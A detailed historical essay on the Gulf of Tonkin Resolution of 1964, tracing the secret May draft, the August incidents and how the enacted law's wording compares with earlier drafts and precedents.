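# The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution and the draft written before the incident

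## The resolution, the incidents and the questions they raise

President Lyndon B. Johnson used the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution as the legal basis for the American war in Vietnam. Congress passed it on 7 August 1964, by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 416 to 0 in the House, and Johnson signed it three days later. The resolution approved in advance whatever force the president judged necessary in Southeast Asia. In spring 1964, the United States had about 16,000 military advisers in South Vietnam. By 1968, it had more than 530,000 troops there, according to the Senate Historical Office's *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (2023).

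Johnson asked for the vote after two reports of North Vietnamese attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam. The first attack, on 2 August, certainly happened, but there is serious doubt that the second, on the night of 4 August, did. Officials had drafted a resolution of this kind by 25 May, ten weeks before the first report.

### March to July: a program and a draft

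Vietnam had been divided since 1954 between a communist state with its capital at Hanoi and an anti-communist one at Saigon that depended on American money and advisers. The Saigon government was losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents whom Hanoi trained and supplied. In March 1964 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara returned from a five-day visit to South Vietnam with a bleak report, published in the State Department's documentary series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. He estimated that the Viet Cong controlled or predominantly influenced about 40 percent of the country's territory (a draft from earlier that month had 30 percent). South Vietnam had gone through two coups in three months, and 35 of the 41 province chiefs in office at the start of the previous November had lost their posts.

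McNamara considered open attacks on North Vietnam but advised against them for the time being. He thought General Nguyen Khanh's new government was so weak that it might collapse during such a campaign. But the last of his twelve recommendations was to prepare forces to begin border operations and retaliation against the North on 72 hours' notice, and a program of "graduated overt military pressure" on 30 days' notice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, accepted the recommendations but warned that they might not be enough without action against Hanoi. Johnson approved all twelve on 17 March at a meeting of the National Security Council, his senior foreign policy and defense advisers.

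The order that put them into effect, McGeorge Bundy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 288* (1964), or NSAM 288, is two paragraphs long. One directs the agencies to carry out McNamara's report, and the other makes the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs responsible for coordinating them. McGeorge Bundy was the president's special assistant for national security affairs. The assistant secretary was his elder brother, William Bundy, who had written the first draft of McNamara's report and would soon send the White House drafts of a congressional resolution.

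Neither NSAM 288 nor any of the twelve recommendations mentions Congress. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 9a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, nevertheless treats NSAM 288 and the resolution as two parts of one preparation, in which NSAM 288 prepared the government and the resolution prepared the American people. The parallel is fair up to a point, since recommendation twelve put military forces on standby and a draft resolution would do the same for political authority. It is harder to show that officials designed the two together, because the idea of a resolution was already circulating. Walt Rostow, who chaired the State Department's Policy Planning Council, had set out the essentials of one in a memorandum to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 13 February, a month before McNamara reported.

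On 24 May Rusk, McNamara, both Bundys and others met at the White House to discuss the worsening position in Laos and Vietnam and the options for military action against the North. Wright and Kraemer (1968) list the meeting among that month's events in *Presidential Decisions The Gulf of Tonkin Attacks of August 1964*, an internal government history. The Top Secret "Draft Resolution on Southeast Asia" is dated 25 May. In June William Bundy sent draft texts to the White House, and on 10 June senior officials used a memorandum by McGeorge Bundy as the starting point for discussing whether to ask Congress for a vote. No request followed, and the May draft stayed inside the executive branch.

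### The patrols, the raids and the two incidents

The United States took part in two operations along the North Vietnamese coast that summer. In a DESOTO patrol, an American destroyer sailed along the coast and gathered intelligence, largely by picking up radio and radar signals. It had orders to stay at least four miles from North Vietnamese territory, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Escalates "DeSoto" Patrols in the Gulf of Tonkin*. The 34A raids were named after Operations Plan 34A, a covert program Johnson had approved at the start of the year. South Vietnamese forces, with American support, attacked targets in the North, some of them from fast patrol boats. Washington did not acknowledge its part in the raids, but the raids themselves were poorly kept secret. On 22 July Nguyen Cao Ky, who commanded South Vietnam's air force, told a news conference that his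 country's combat teams had been raiding the North by air, sea and land for three years.

How far the two operations were connected became contentious. Wright and Kraemer hold that the August patrol had no connection with the raids, and the destroyer did have instructions to stay out of areas where raids were under way. Yet according to the Vietnam War Commemoration, one of the patrols' main aims was to find out how closely China and North Vietnam coordinated their coastal defenses against the 34A raids. That aim gave the patrols some connection with the raids, and a North Vietnamese commander might understandably not have told them apart.

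On the night of 30–31 July, 34A boats shelled the island of Hon Me, a few miles off the North Vietnamese coast. The date comes from a chronology by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Later on 31 July, the destroyer USS Maddox turned north to begin its patrol. On the afternoon of 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats chased it. According to Wright and Kraemer, the Maddox fired three warning shots when the boats were within 9,000 yards, and the boats attacked with machine guns and at least three torpedoes. The destroyer and four jets from the carrier Ticonderoga fired back. After about twenty minutes, two of the boats were damaged, the third was dead in the water, and one machine-gun bullet had hit the Maddox.

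Johnson did not retaliate for this first incident. McNamara later testified that he had thought it might be a miscalculation or the impulse of a local commander. But in a phone call the morning after the incident, he brought up the 34A raids and told Johnson there was "no question that that had bearing on it," according to a transcript reprinted in Fitzgerald's *Tonkin Gulf Package of Documents* (1999).

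Johnson sent a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, to join the patrol. South Vietnamese boats raided the coast again on the night of 3–4 August, about 70 miles from the two ships. The following night, which was the morning of 4 August in Washington, the destroyers reported that torpedo boats were attacking them some 60 to 65 miles out to sea. Within hours, the commander on the scene was questioning his own reports of this second incident. Johnson had decided on air strikes by the end of lunch. He told congressional leaders that evening and the public at 11:36 p.m., when the first planes were already in the air. In the first open American attack on North Vietnam, Navy pilots flew 64 sorties against four torpedo-boat bases and the oil depot at Vinh, and lost two aircraft.

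The request for a resolution reached Congress on 5 August. J. William Fulbright of Arkansas, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and an old friend of Johnson's, took charge of it in the Senate. Wayne Morse of Oregon, also a Democrat, led the opposition, and only Ernest Gruening of Alaska voted with him. Morse's opposition cannot have surprised the White House. At a briefing there in April, he had told the president that he disagreed entirely with the program for South Vietnam and wanted a settlement through the United Nations and the regional alliance.

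### Why Johnson wanted a vote

Johnson ordered the strikes on his own authority as commander in chief. He told the congressional leaders on 4 August that he did not think a resolution was necessary, but that it was "better to have it in the light of what we did in Korea." In 1950, when Johnson was a senator, President Harry Truman had taken the country to war in Korea without a vote in Congress. When the fighting became difficult, many members, especially Republicans, turned on Truman, and Korea became "Mr. Truman's war," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution*. McGeorge Bundy's June memorandum had also cited Korea as a precedent for a president acting alone, though it called such precedents "ample, if not always encouraging."

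President Dwight Eisenhower had set a more attractive example by asking Congress to approve the use of force in advance, in 1955 over Formosa (now Taiwan) and in 1957 over the Middle East. He did not take the country to war on either occasion. The Senate Historical Office names these two resolutions as the models for Johnson's. Johnson, then, chiefly wanted Congress to share in the decision, because it would find it harder to disown a war it had voted for.

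A vote would also show Hanoi and Beijing that the country was united, three months before an election in which the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was accusing Johnson of weakness over Vietnam. Johnson gave the coming campaign as an additional reason for the resolution in his message to Congress. These benefits all depended on a lopsided result. Johnson told congressional leaders on 4 August that it would be "very damaging to ask for it and not get it," and that worry gave him at least as much reason to care about the timing of the request as about its wording.

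Johnson raised the resolution with the congressional leaders on the evening of 4 August, before he announced the strikes and before any pollster could have asked about them. He may well have expected public support, but he did not wait to measure it. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Tonkin Gulf Resolution* is therefore wrong to link the decision to go to Congress with opinion polls after 4 August, in one of which 85 percent of Americans approved of his handling of the incidents and 3 percent disapproved.

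Johnson asked for a joint resolution, which becomes law when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it. H.J. Res. 1145 therefore became a statute, Public Law 88-408. A concurrent resolution also passes both houses, but it needs no signature and ordinarily lacks the force of law. The statute let Congress use a concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto, to end the authority it had granted.

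### A secret proposal and a crisis in the same hands

The idea that crises help existing proposals become law is familiar. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 preface to his book *Capitalism and Freedom* that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around." Two years later, the political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, described "policy windows," short periods when a pressing problem and a favorable political mood coincide and advocates can push through a solution they have long kept ready.

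Friedman and Kingdon mostly had in mind proposals that circulate among economists, officials, lobbyists and legislators, where rivals can criticize them and offer alternatives. Only people with access to Top Secret papers could do that with the May draft. The officials who had the draft also had the ship reports and intercepted messages, knew about the raids, and decided how much of this to tell Congress. On 6 August Morse, acting on a tip from a Pentagon officer, asked McNamara whether the North Vietnamese might have taken recent covert operations as a provocation. McNamara said no, although three days earlier he had told the president that the North Vietnamese had undoubtedly connected the raids with the destroyer.

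A legal instrument that officials draft before an event, and that later serves to justify it, can be called a ready text. Custody of such a text means control over who can see it, who can change it and when it goes forward. The importance of custody is easy to overrate in this case. The State Department spent part of the afternoon of 4 August drafting a resolution, and the text Rusk read to the National Security Council that evening was shorter than the May draft. Competent lawyers working from two Eisenhower resolutions could perhaps have written it without the May draft. What did custody of the text make possible that an afternoon's drafting would not have?

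The other question is what follows for the law, and for those who voted for it, if the incident behind it is doubtful. At the meeting where Rusk read out the new draft, Carl Rowan, the head of the government's overseas information agency, asked whether anyone knew for a fact that the attack had taken place. "We will know definitely in the morning," McNamara replied, according to the State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National Security Council*. The planes took off that night. The Miller Center's *The Tonkin Gulf Resolution* judges that by the day Johnson signed the resolution into law, several senior officials and probably the president himself had concluded that there had likely been no attack.

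## The draft texts compared with the law

The May draft is six typed pages long. The resolution that Congress passed ten weeks later consists of three opening paragraphs and three short sections. *Military Pressures Against NVN*, the Pentagon Papers volume on July to October 1964, reprints both texts and says that the May proposal "proved very useful in largely the same language just two months later." If so, officials had written most of the law before any ship reported an attack. We can check this by comparing both texts with the August draft, which Rusk read to the National Security Council on the evening of 4 August, to see which words were new that day and which came earlier or later.

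A joint resolution often opens with recitals, paragraphs beginning "Whereas" in which Congress gives its reasons. The sections that follow have the legal force. The 1964 resolution relies on the Southeast Asia Collective Defense Treaty, an alliance of eight countries including the United States. In a protocol to the treaty, the members extended its protection to South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, which had not joined. These are the "protocol states" in the table below.

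| Clause | May draft (25 May) | August draft (4 August) | Resolution (introduced 5 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | North Vietnam's breaches of the Geneva settlements of 1954 and 1962, with Chinese support; subversion, terror and infiltration | "Unprovoked armed attacks" on American warships, followed by the Geneva breaches; no mention of China | North Vietnamese naval units "deliberately and repeatedly attacked" American ships, as part of a wider campaign; no mention of Geneva |
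| Who decides | The president, "if the President determines the necessity thereof" | Congress "supports the determination of the President, as Commander-in-Chief" | Congress "approves and supports" the president's determination; help to other countries is "as the President determines" |
| Force to protect American forces | No clause | "Appropriate force" against any unprovoked attack, and other steps to protect the forces | "All necessary measures" against any armed attack, and "to prevent further aggression" |
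| Force to help other countries | "All measures, including the commitment of armed forces" | "All measures including the use of armed force" | "All necessary steps, including the use of armed force" |
| For whom | South Vietnam or Laos, on request | Any nation in Southeast Asia, on request | Any member or protocol state of the treaty, on request |
| Against what | Aggression or subversion from any Communist country | Aggression or subversion | Not specified; help is "in defense of its freedom" |
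| Legal limits | None | The United Nations Charter | The Constitution, the Charter and the treaty |
| Money | Foreign aid funds for fiscal years 1964 and 1965, with the sums left blank | None | None |
| Expiry | None | None | When the president determines that the area is reasonably secure, or earlier by concurrent resolution |

### The wording that lasted

The resolution kept the May draft's most important feature, the president's discretion. Under both texts, a threatened government had to ask for help, and the president then decided whether to fight for it and by what means. He did not have to consult Congress beforehand or report to it afterward. Neither text limited where American forces could operate, so a request from Saigon could lead to bombing in North Vietnam.

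The resolution raised the number of countries the President could help from two to ten. Besides the three protocol states, it covered Australia, France, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and the United Kingdom. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Promoting the Maintenance of International Peace and Security in Southeast Asia* (1964), the report that accompanied the resolution to the House floor, treats the resolution as covering Laos and Cambodia, although Cambodia had by then renounced the treaty's protection. Unlike the resolution, the August draft covered every nation in Southeast Asia, so it would have included Burma and Indonesia, which were outside the treaty.

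Rusk assured the committee that the resolution did not apply to aggression that was "not Communist in origin," because the United States had attached an understanding to that effect to the treaty. The May draft included this limit in its text, whereas the law relied on the treaty for it. The purpose of the help also became less specific, from defending a government's "independence and territorial integrity" in the May draft to defending its "freedom" in the law.

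The State Department's drafters clearly worked from the May text, or something derived from it, on the afternoon of 4 August, though they could have written a resolution from the Eisenhower precedents alone. Two of the August draft's six recitals repeat the May text almost word for word. In both versions North Vietnam is "carrying out a systematic plan for the subversion of the Government" in Saigon, and using Laos for "the infiltration of arms and equipment" into the South. Both then give the same details in the same order, including the "ruthless use of terror" against a "peaceful population."

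Some of the May wording is missing from the August draft but appears in the law. The May draft stated that the United States "desires only" peace for the peoples of the region and the freedom to settle their own future. The August draft replaced this with a clumsier clause about assisting South Vietnam "solely to assure" such an outcome. The law restores the May wording almost exactly, but omits the phrase "by their neighbors." It also restores the statement that the region is "vital to its national interest and to world peace," which the August draft had reduced to something "required by the national interest." Whoever finished the resolution therefore had another text besides the page Rusk had read out. It may have been the May draft or one of the texts that William Bundy sent to the White House in June.

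### From the Geneva accords to the ships

The May draft bases its case on two international settlements. The Geneva Accords of 1954 ended France's war in Indochina and divided Vietnam, and the Geneva agreements of 1962 committed their signatories to respect the neutrality of Laos. Most of the draft's eight recitals concern these settlements, accusing North Vietnam of breaking both and twice accusing China of helping it. None of the recitals mentions an incident. Because the draft describes conduct going back years, officials could have sent it to Congress at almost any time, but it gave Congress no particular reason to act then.

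According to Wright and Kraemer, the "disagreeable questions" McGeorge Bundy expected from Congress in June included "what change in the situation requires such a resolution now?" The August draft addressed this question in its opening recital, which cited attacks on American warships. The Geneva material remained lower down, but by the next day a single recital about a "deliberate and systematic campaign of aggression" had replaced it.

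The August draft did not mention China, which the May draft had named. The sources give no reason for the change, but the officials who approved the August draft were about to bomb North Vietnam, China's neighbor, and McNamara reported at the same meeting that a Chinese air regiment was moving there. They had already ruled out one target because it was too close to the Chinese border. A congressional accusation against Beijing would have been inconsistent with that caution.

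The enacted text also omits the word "unprovoked," which occurs three times in the August draft, twice with legal effect. The draft supported the president in repelling "any unprovoked attack," which would have let critics argue that a provoked attack fell outside the resolution. At the meeting where Rusk read this draft, John McCone, the director of the CIA, told Johnson that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively to our attacks on their off-shore islands," according to the State Department's notes. The enacted text describes American ships as "lawfully present" and lets the president respond to "any armed attack." No document explains the deletion, and it may have been mere tidying. McNamara had no qualms about the word, since he told the House committee on 6 August that the attacks had been "deliberate and unprovoked." But the deletion meant that support for the president no longer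 depended on what the 34A raids had done.

One attack on 2 August could not have justified the adverb "repeatedly", so Congress was stating the second incident as fact in a statute. But the word appears in a recital, and the powers do not depend on the recitals. Section 1 covers any future armed attack on American forces, and Section 2 requires only a request from a covered country and the president's decision. Neither depends on the events of 4 August, so if the destroyers were firing at nothing that night, the preamble was wrong but the authority was unaffected. In this respect the law resembled the May draft, which mentioned no incident.

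Section 1 has no counterpart in the May draft. It began on 4 August as a clause about protecting American forces. Overnight, the drafters added the words "and to prevent further aggression," without specifying whose aggression, against whom or where. Section 2 covers only listed countries that request help. The added phrase in section 1 has neither limit, and on a broad reading it could support almost anything the president did under section 2. The clause about American forces was already broad. The United States had thousands of military advisers in South Vietnam, and a Viet Cong raid on their barracks would be an "armed attack against the forces of the United States" just as a torpedo attack on a ship would.

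The May draft had more than two pages about money that are not in the law. They made the draft a plan for running an aid program, some of it secret, as well as a statement about force. The president could have spent foreign aid funds on assistance under the resolution, up to limits that the drafters left blank. For part of the money, he could have certified that it was inadvisable to say how he was using it, and the certificate would have served as a sufficient voucher. Other clauses would have let agencies lend staff to the effort and pay them outside the usual government scales.

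Half of the funding section was also out of date by August, because it provided money for fiscal years 1964 and 1965, and fiscal year 1964 had ended on 30 June. Without the section, Congress did not have to discuss sums or ask what the unexplained spending was for. The sources do not show that officials removed it for that purpose, but a resolution with no budget was easier to pass in three days.

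### What came from earlier laws

In his message of 5 August, Johnson suggested that the resolution "could well be based upon" earlier ones on Formosa, the Middle East and Cuba. The House committee's report includes this message and testimony in which Rusk compared the earlier resolutions' language on force. The 1955 Formosa resolution authorized the president "to employ the Armed Forces of the United States." In 1957 Congress declared that the United States was "prepared to use armed forces" in the Middle East. In 1962 it declared that the country was determined to prevent Cuban subversion in the hemisphere "by whatever means may be necessary, including the use of arms." Rusk thought the Cuba resolution was the closest to the new text.

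He was right about the phrase on means. The rest of section 2 most closely follows the Middle East resolution, Public Law 85-7, and borrowing from it had begun in May. The 1957 law describes the "independence and integrity" of the nations of the Middle East as vital to the national interest and world peace. It then provides that "if the President determines the necessity thereof, the United States is prepared" to use armed forces to help any of those nations that asks. The May draft uses the same sequence but replaces the Middle East with South Vietnam and Laos. The 1957 law also let Eisenhower spend up to $200 million of existing foreign aid funds, and the May draft's funding section follows that provision and keeps much of its phrasing.

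The drafters copied the core of the secret draft from the 1957 law, which was public, but their changes are more revealing. The 1957 law applied to "armed aggression" by a country under the control of international communism, while the May draft applied to the broader "aggression or subversion," which suited a guerrilla war in which Hanoi sent trained men and weapons and relied heavily on local insurgents. The 1957 law also required any use of force to be consistent with the Constitution and American treaty obligations, required the president to report to Congress twice a year, and let Congress end the authority by concurrent resolution. The May draft gave the president the same powers without any of these conditions, though it was unfinished, as the blank sums show, and its drafters may have meant to add them later.

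Two of those limits came back in the August resolution, but the twice-yearly report did not. The resolution's commitment to other countries begins "Consonant with the Constitution," which echoes the 1957 condition. The resolution ends with an expiry clause that, as the House committee noted, "follows closely" the one from 1957. The part under which the president decides that the area is safe is even closer to the Formosa resolution, which has the same words about "international conditions created by action of the United Nations or otherwise." Congress's right to end the authority sooner comes from the 1957 law. The August draft has neither provision, so someone added them at the last stage.

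The law set only a weak limit on how long the president's authority would last. The committee decided against a fixed end date because it thought Communist pressure in the region was persistent. The authority could end only if the president gave up his own power by declaring the region secure, or if majorities in both houses voted to take it from him, possibly while American forces were fighting.

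The summary notes of the 4 August meeting describe the text before the Council as "similar to the Mid-East resolution." This overstates the August draft's resemblance to that resolution, since the draft has neither the 1957 resolution's formula about presidential necessity nor an expiry clause. Its declarations that the United States "will not tolerate" attacks and will take necessary measures to prevent them are closer to the Cuba resolution, which stated what the country was determined to do and did not explicitly give the president any power. The description fits the May draft much better and the final law somewhat better.

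None of the 1964 clauses on force uses the word "authorized," which Congress had used in the 1955 Formosa resolution to let the president use the armed forces. In the May draft, the president is "authorized" to spend money, but the clause on fighting says that the United States "is prepared." In section 1 of the Tonkin resolution, Congress "approves and supports the determination of the President," where "determination" most naturally means resolve. Rusk told the committee that this section concerned actions the president already had "the authority and obligation to take" as commander in chief. The committee concluded that the resolution stayed out of the dispute over where the president's war powers ended and those of Congress began. It quoted its own earlier report on Formosa, which said that the two branches together had all the power they needed.

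This wording suited Johnson because he could treat the resolution as permission if anyone asked whether he had it, and as a statement of support if he preferred to rely on his own powers. It also suited members of Congress who wanted to back the president without deciding whether he needed their permission. But the text did not settle whether he could have fought the same war without the resolution.

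The phrase "largely the same language" is wrong as a description of the whole document. Of the law's three recitals, only the one about American motives comes from the May draft, not the two about attacks and aggression. Section 2 also comes from May, though the law lists more countries and adds some legal conditions. Section 1 was new in August, and the expiry clause does not appear in the May draft. Most of the May draft, including nearly all of the Geneva history and the whole section on money, is absent from the law. The phrase is much closer to the truth about the power to go to war for South Vietnam, which officials had drafted by 25 May in words that still had the same meaning in August.

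### Who wrote the drafts, and when

The May draft bears no author's name, and the State Department's editors state that the August text does not indicate who drafted it. That was common for papers of this kind. The department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume I, Vietnam, 1964* attributes an unsigned paper of 15 June, prepared for a meeting at the department, to McGeorge Bundy only because his brother named him as the author in an unpublished manuscript.

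The evidence of involvement in the early drafting is strongest for William Bundy. Wright and Kraemer list the texts he sent to the White House in June as an attachment to their history but do not quote them, so it is uncertain how those texts relate to the May draft. McGeorge Bundy's memorandum of 10 June describes a resolution giving "general authority" for whatever the president judged necessary to defend "the peace and security in the area." That wording is closer to the regional scope of the August texts than to the May draft, which covered two countries, so the scope may have begun to widen in June. William Bundy may well have written the May draft too, given his post and the date, but the evidence is circumstantial.

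The evidence is weaker for George Ball, the under secretary of state. He attended the White House meeting of 24 May, the day before the date on the draft, and chaired a meeting at the State Department on 30 May. He was close to the discussion, but none of these records connects him with the wording. As for the department's lawyers, someone who knew foreign aid law well must have worked on the May draft, since its money section refers to four other statutes. A lawyer is the obvious candidate, but the 1957 law had already supplied part of the text. The August draft came out of the State Department, and it is not known who wrote it.

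The wording was finalized in less than a day. When the Council met at 6:15 p.m. on 4 August, it had the August draft before it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the signing lists that text as "an earlier draft" of the resolution. On 5 August Fulbright introduced the finished text in the Senate, and Thomas Morgan, chairman of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, introduced it in the House. A fuller version may already have existed alongside the one Rusk read out, which would explain how the older phrases reappeared. But the statement that North Vietnam had "repeatedly" attacked American ships cannot have been written before 4 August.

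Congress did not change the resolution's wording between its introduction on 5 August and Johnson's signature, according to DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site. Johnson's message to Congress had tactfully recommended a resolution and suggested models, as if Congress were going to write it, but the executive branch had already done so. The enrolled act, *To promote the maintenance of international peace and security in southeast Asia* (1964), is therefore entirely an executive text.

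Accounts differ on when that text was drafted. The Vietnam War Commemoration says "some weeks" before the incidents, while the Senate Historical Office says "months before." The New York Times, in its 1971 articles on the Pentagon Papers, dated a draft to May, when planners also drew up a list of bombing targets as part of the same proposed "scenario." The surviving draft supports the May date, and 25 May was 69 days before the first incident.

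The oldest dated text of the resolution is the May draft. The main clause on helping other countries was therefore ten weeks old when Johnson's request reached Congress, while the resolution as Congress received it was at most a day old. The common claim that the text was six months old is about right only for the proposal, which Rostow had outlined to Rusk on 13 February. William Bundy's first draft of McNamara's report, from the start of March, is not evidence of an earlier text. The State Department's *The McNamara-Taylor Mission To Vietnam and the McNamara Report, March 4–April 3* quotes his description of it as an "overall vehicle for thought" and does not mention a resolution.

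## Internal papers: why the draft was written and held back

The May draft was one step in a timetable for bombing North Vietnam. Officials in the Defense and State Departments had been writing such timetables, which they called scenarios, since March. According to the February–June volume of *Military Pressures Against NVN*, an annex to McNamara's March report listed a congressional resolution among the political preparations for attacking the North, along with a white paper on Hanoi's role, a statement by the president and consultations with other governments. The annex ties the resolution to the March program more closely than the report's twelve recommendations do.

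In the spring scenarios, South Vietnam would first attack the North openly with covert help from American air units. The United States would join in openly only if Hanoi or Beijing escalated. Michael Forrestal sent McGeorge Bundy one version on 31 March. His *Memorandum From Michael V. Forrestal of the National Security Council Staff* (1964) warned that the scenario would offend the Joint Chiefs, some of whom wanted direct American involvement at once. His group let it go to the Chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, only as "a draft with no official standing." Congress had a small part in these versions. Officials would brief "friendly" members, and the president would later consult the leaders.

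On 17 May communist forces in Laos began an offensive that won them much of the Plain of Jars, in the north of the country. Five days later Rusk cabled Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, that the United States could not carry out substantial attacks on the North without acknowledging them. Foreign observers in the North would probably notice them, and someone in Saigon might leak the news. If the attacks had to be public, the administration needed public support for them, and the next scenario put a vote in Congress near the beginning.

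### A vote twenty days before the bombing

The scenario of 23 May took the form of a draft memorandum to the president. It counted the days to the first air strike, and its main steps were these:

| Days before the first strike | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 30 | Johnson launches the resolution in a speech |
| 20 | Congress passes it |
| 16 | The Pacific command begins quietly positioning supplies |
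| 15 | General Khanh, South Vietnam's leader, agrees to open air attacks on the North |
| 14 | Washington asks Thailand and the Philippines to accept American forces, and other allies for support |
| 13 | The government publishes its evidence that Hanoi supplies and directs the Viet Cong |
| 12 | American forces start to move |
| 10 | Khanh publicly demands that the North stop |
| 3 | Johnson tells the public that action may come |
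| 0 | The strikes begin, and the United States goes to the United Nations and calls for a conference on Vietnam |

The paper allowed ten days between the president's speech and the vote. Congress would have voted a week before the government published its full evidence against Hanoi, and more than two weeks before Johnson warned the public. The paper described the resolution as "approving past actions and authorizing whatever is necessary with respect to Vietnam." Taken literally, "past actions" included the covert 34A raids.

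The strikes would begin with mines in North Vietnamese ports and attacks on bridges and trains, then spread to fuel stores, airfields, barracks and industry. South Vietnamese planes would go first, and American planes could join them. The bombing would continue during negotiations until armed resistance in the South had stopped and the North was sending its radio messages to the South uncoded, presumably so the Americans could check them. The scale of this plan explains why the May draft put so few limits on the president.

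The Executive Committee, a group of Johnson's senior advisers, discussed the scenario on 24 and 25 May and had an intelligence estimate to consider. The agencies thought Hanoi might reduce the fighting for a time, but saw a "significant danger" that Hanoi would fight on because it believed the United States would not commit to a major ground war. They also thought the strikes would do little to weaken the insurgents' ability to keep fighting, because the main sources of communist strength in South Vietnam were local.

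On 25 May the committee apparently gave up the timetable. The May draft, which was part of that plan, bears the same date. The Pentagon Papers call the evidence for the committee's reasons "far from conclusive" but judge that fear of an escalating war weighed heavily.

The committee, however, kept the resolution on a list of separate steps that it could take in a flexible order. It recommended that Johnson decide to use force if necessary, because it assumed that a visible decision gave the best chance of never having to carry it out. In the scenario, the resolution cleared the way for an attack. Now it was also meant to frighten Hanoi into making an attack unnecessary. Both purposes called for the same text, because a threat would be credible only if Congress had really given the president its support.

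Johnson seems to have approved little of this beyond a conference in Honolulu. On 27 May he told McGeorge Bundy by phone that he was worried about another Korea, according to History.com's *Lyndon Johnson expresses doubts about Vietnam War*. The same day Poland proposed a form of talks on Laos that Washington found acceptable, and the crisis that had sped up the planning began to ease.

### Honolulu, 1–2 June

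Fifty-five people attended the conference, but only about fifteen joined the restricted sessions, according to the State Department's notes on the conference records. There, the senior officials discussed the resolution as preparation for a wider war, mainly in case the position in Laos collapsed.

Lodge asked whether they needed a resolution at all. If the United States did no more than answer each North Vietnamese action with an air attack, he saw no reason to go to Congress. Rusk, McNamara and McCone disagreed, and their arguments were mostly about what might follow the first attacks. McNamara said the United States had to protect South Vietnam against retaliation and might have to send as many as seven divisions. Rusk pointed out that the president might have to call up reserves, always a sensitive matter in Congress, and that the public was badly divided. McCone thought passing the resolution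 would itself be "an enormous deterrent." William Sullivan, who headed the State Department's Vietnam Committee, then read the text aloud, and the group discussed it briefly.

The same group had just been discussing nuclear weapons. Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, insisted that American forces could not hold off the communists on the ground without them. Taylor doubted this. McNamara stressed that they were preparing for a drastic Chinese or North Vietnamese reaction because it was possible, and that nobody had judged it probable. Still, the men who heard Sullivan read the draft knew that it might have to cover a war with China. Lodge's point held for a single reprisal, which did not need a text like this.

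Officials at the conference gave several reasons to wait. Rusk opposed quick action unless the communists in Laos drove toward the Mekong. McNamara thought the administration would need at least 30 days to prepare public opinion. The generals wanted two months to arrange shipping and reserve units for a large force. The rainy season ruled out a substantial offensive in southern Laos until mid-November, and Khanh's government might not be secure before the end of the year.

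Johnson said publicly during the conference that it was not the time to announce "any additional specific programs." On 3 June, as the team returned, McGeorge Bundy told Johnson in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1964) that nobody was recommending a major decision. Rusk and McNamara were inclined to put off military action for several weeks and "possibly for quite a lot longer." The only major new agreement Bundy reported was to put one official in charge of public information on Vietnam in each capital. But he warned that Laos was still the most likely trigger of larger decisions.

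### Five disagreeable questions

McGeorge Bundy's memorandum of 10 June treated the resolution as a separate choice. Officials discussed it at the White House at 5:30 that afternoon, without the president. Most agencies firmly supported asking Congress for general authority to defend the region. A resolution would show other governments, before the president had to use force, that the country stood behind him in an election year.

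They also expected that the administration would have to campaign hard for the resolution, and that the campaign would probably require a "substantial increase in the commitment of U.S. prestige and power" to success in Southeast Asia. A president who had told the country that the region was vital would find it harder to accept a compromise there. If he asked for the authority and then didn't use it, Hanoi might reasonably conclude that he was bluffing.

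Members of Congress and the public were also sure to ask "disagreeable questions." The Pentagon Papers lists five, and the government's own papers suggest why officials did not want to answer them.

The first question was whether the resolution gave the president a blank check to go to war. The May draft set so few limits on him that an honest answer would have been close to yes. The second question was what kinds of force he could use. Eight days earlier, the officials at Honolulu had discussed seven divisions and nuclear weapons.

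The administration would also have had to explain what had changed to make a resolution necessary. The offensive in Laos might have been an answer in May, but by June there was a diplomatic plan for Laos and the generals were slightly more hopeful about South Vietnam. The fourth question was whether the United States could achieve its aims without military force. To answer it, the administration would have had to defend bombing that its own intelligence agencies expected to have little effect on the insurgents' capabilities.

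The last question was whether Southeast Asia mattered enough to American interests. Johnson had raised a version of this question when he asked his advisers whether the rest of the region would necessarily fall if Laos and South Vietnam did. On 9 June the CIA's Board of National Estimates replied that probably no country except Cambodia would quickly follow. But the Board thought the loss would be "profoundly damaging" to the American position in the Far East, because allies would doubt other American promises. That is a serious argument for staying, but it is much harder to explain in a campaign than the domino theory.

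Officials kept working on their answers. The papers that McGeorge Bundy sent Rusk and McNamara on 15 June included an index of fourteen questions about a possible resolution, and a separate paper contained draft answers. An official who had worked through these questions would be much better prepared for a hearing than a senator seeing the text for the first time.

### The case for going ahead and the decision not to

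William Bundy made the case for an immediate resolution on 12 June. He had no particular use of force in mind and did not expect the United States to attack North Vietnam soon, but thought that events in Laos or South Vietnam might make it reconsider. Khanh and Souvanna Phouma, the neutralist prime minister of Laos, might lose heart if the talks on Laos stalled or looked like a retreat. A resolution would reassure them and give the administration "complete flexibility" during "the coming political months." Bundy wanted the vote before the election campaign made it harder to get.

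Rusk, McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and their principal advisers met at the State Department on 15 June to settle what to recommend. That afternoon McGeorge Bundy gave them a paper with quite a long list of what the United States could still do if "we do not now decide" either to begin major operations against the North or to ask for a resolution. American planes could continue reconnaissance over Laos and strike targets there. After "appropriate provocation," the United States or South Vietnam could carry out small strikes on the North. Washington could also send limited air and naval forces to the region, support Khanh and Souvanna, and press its allies to do more in Saigon. Large deployments of ground troops seemed more doubtful without a decision to attack the North.

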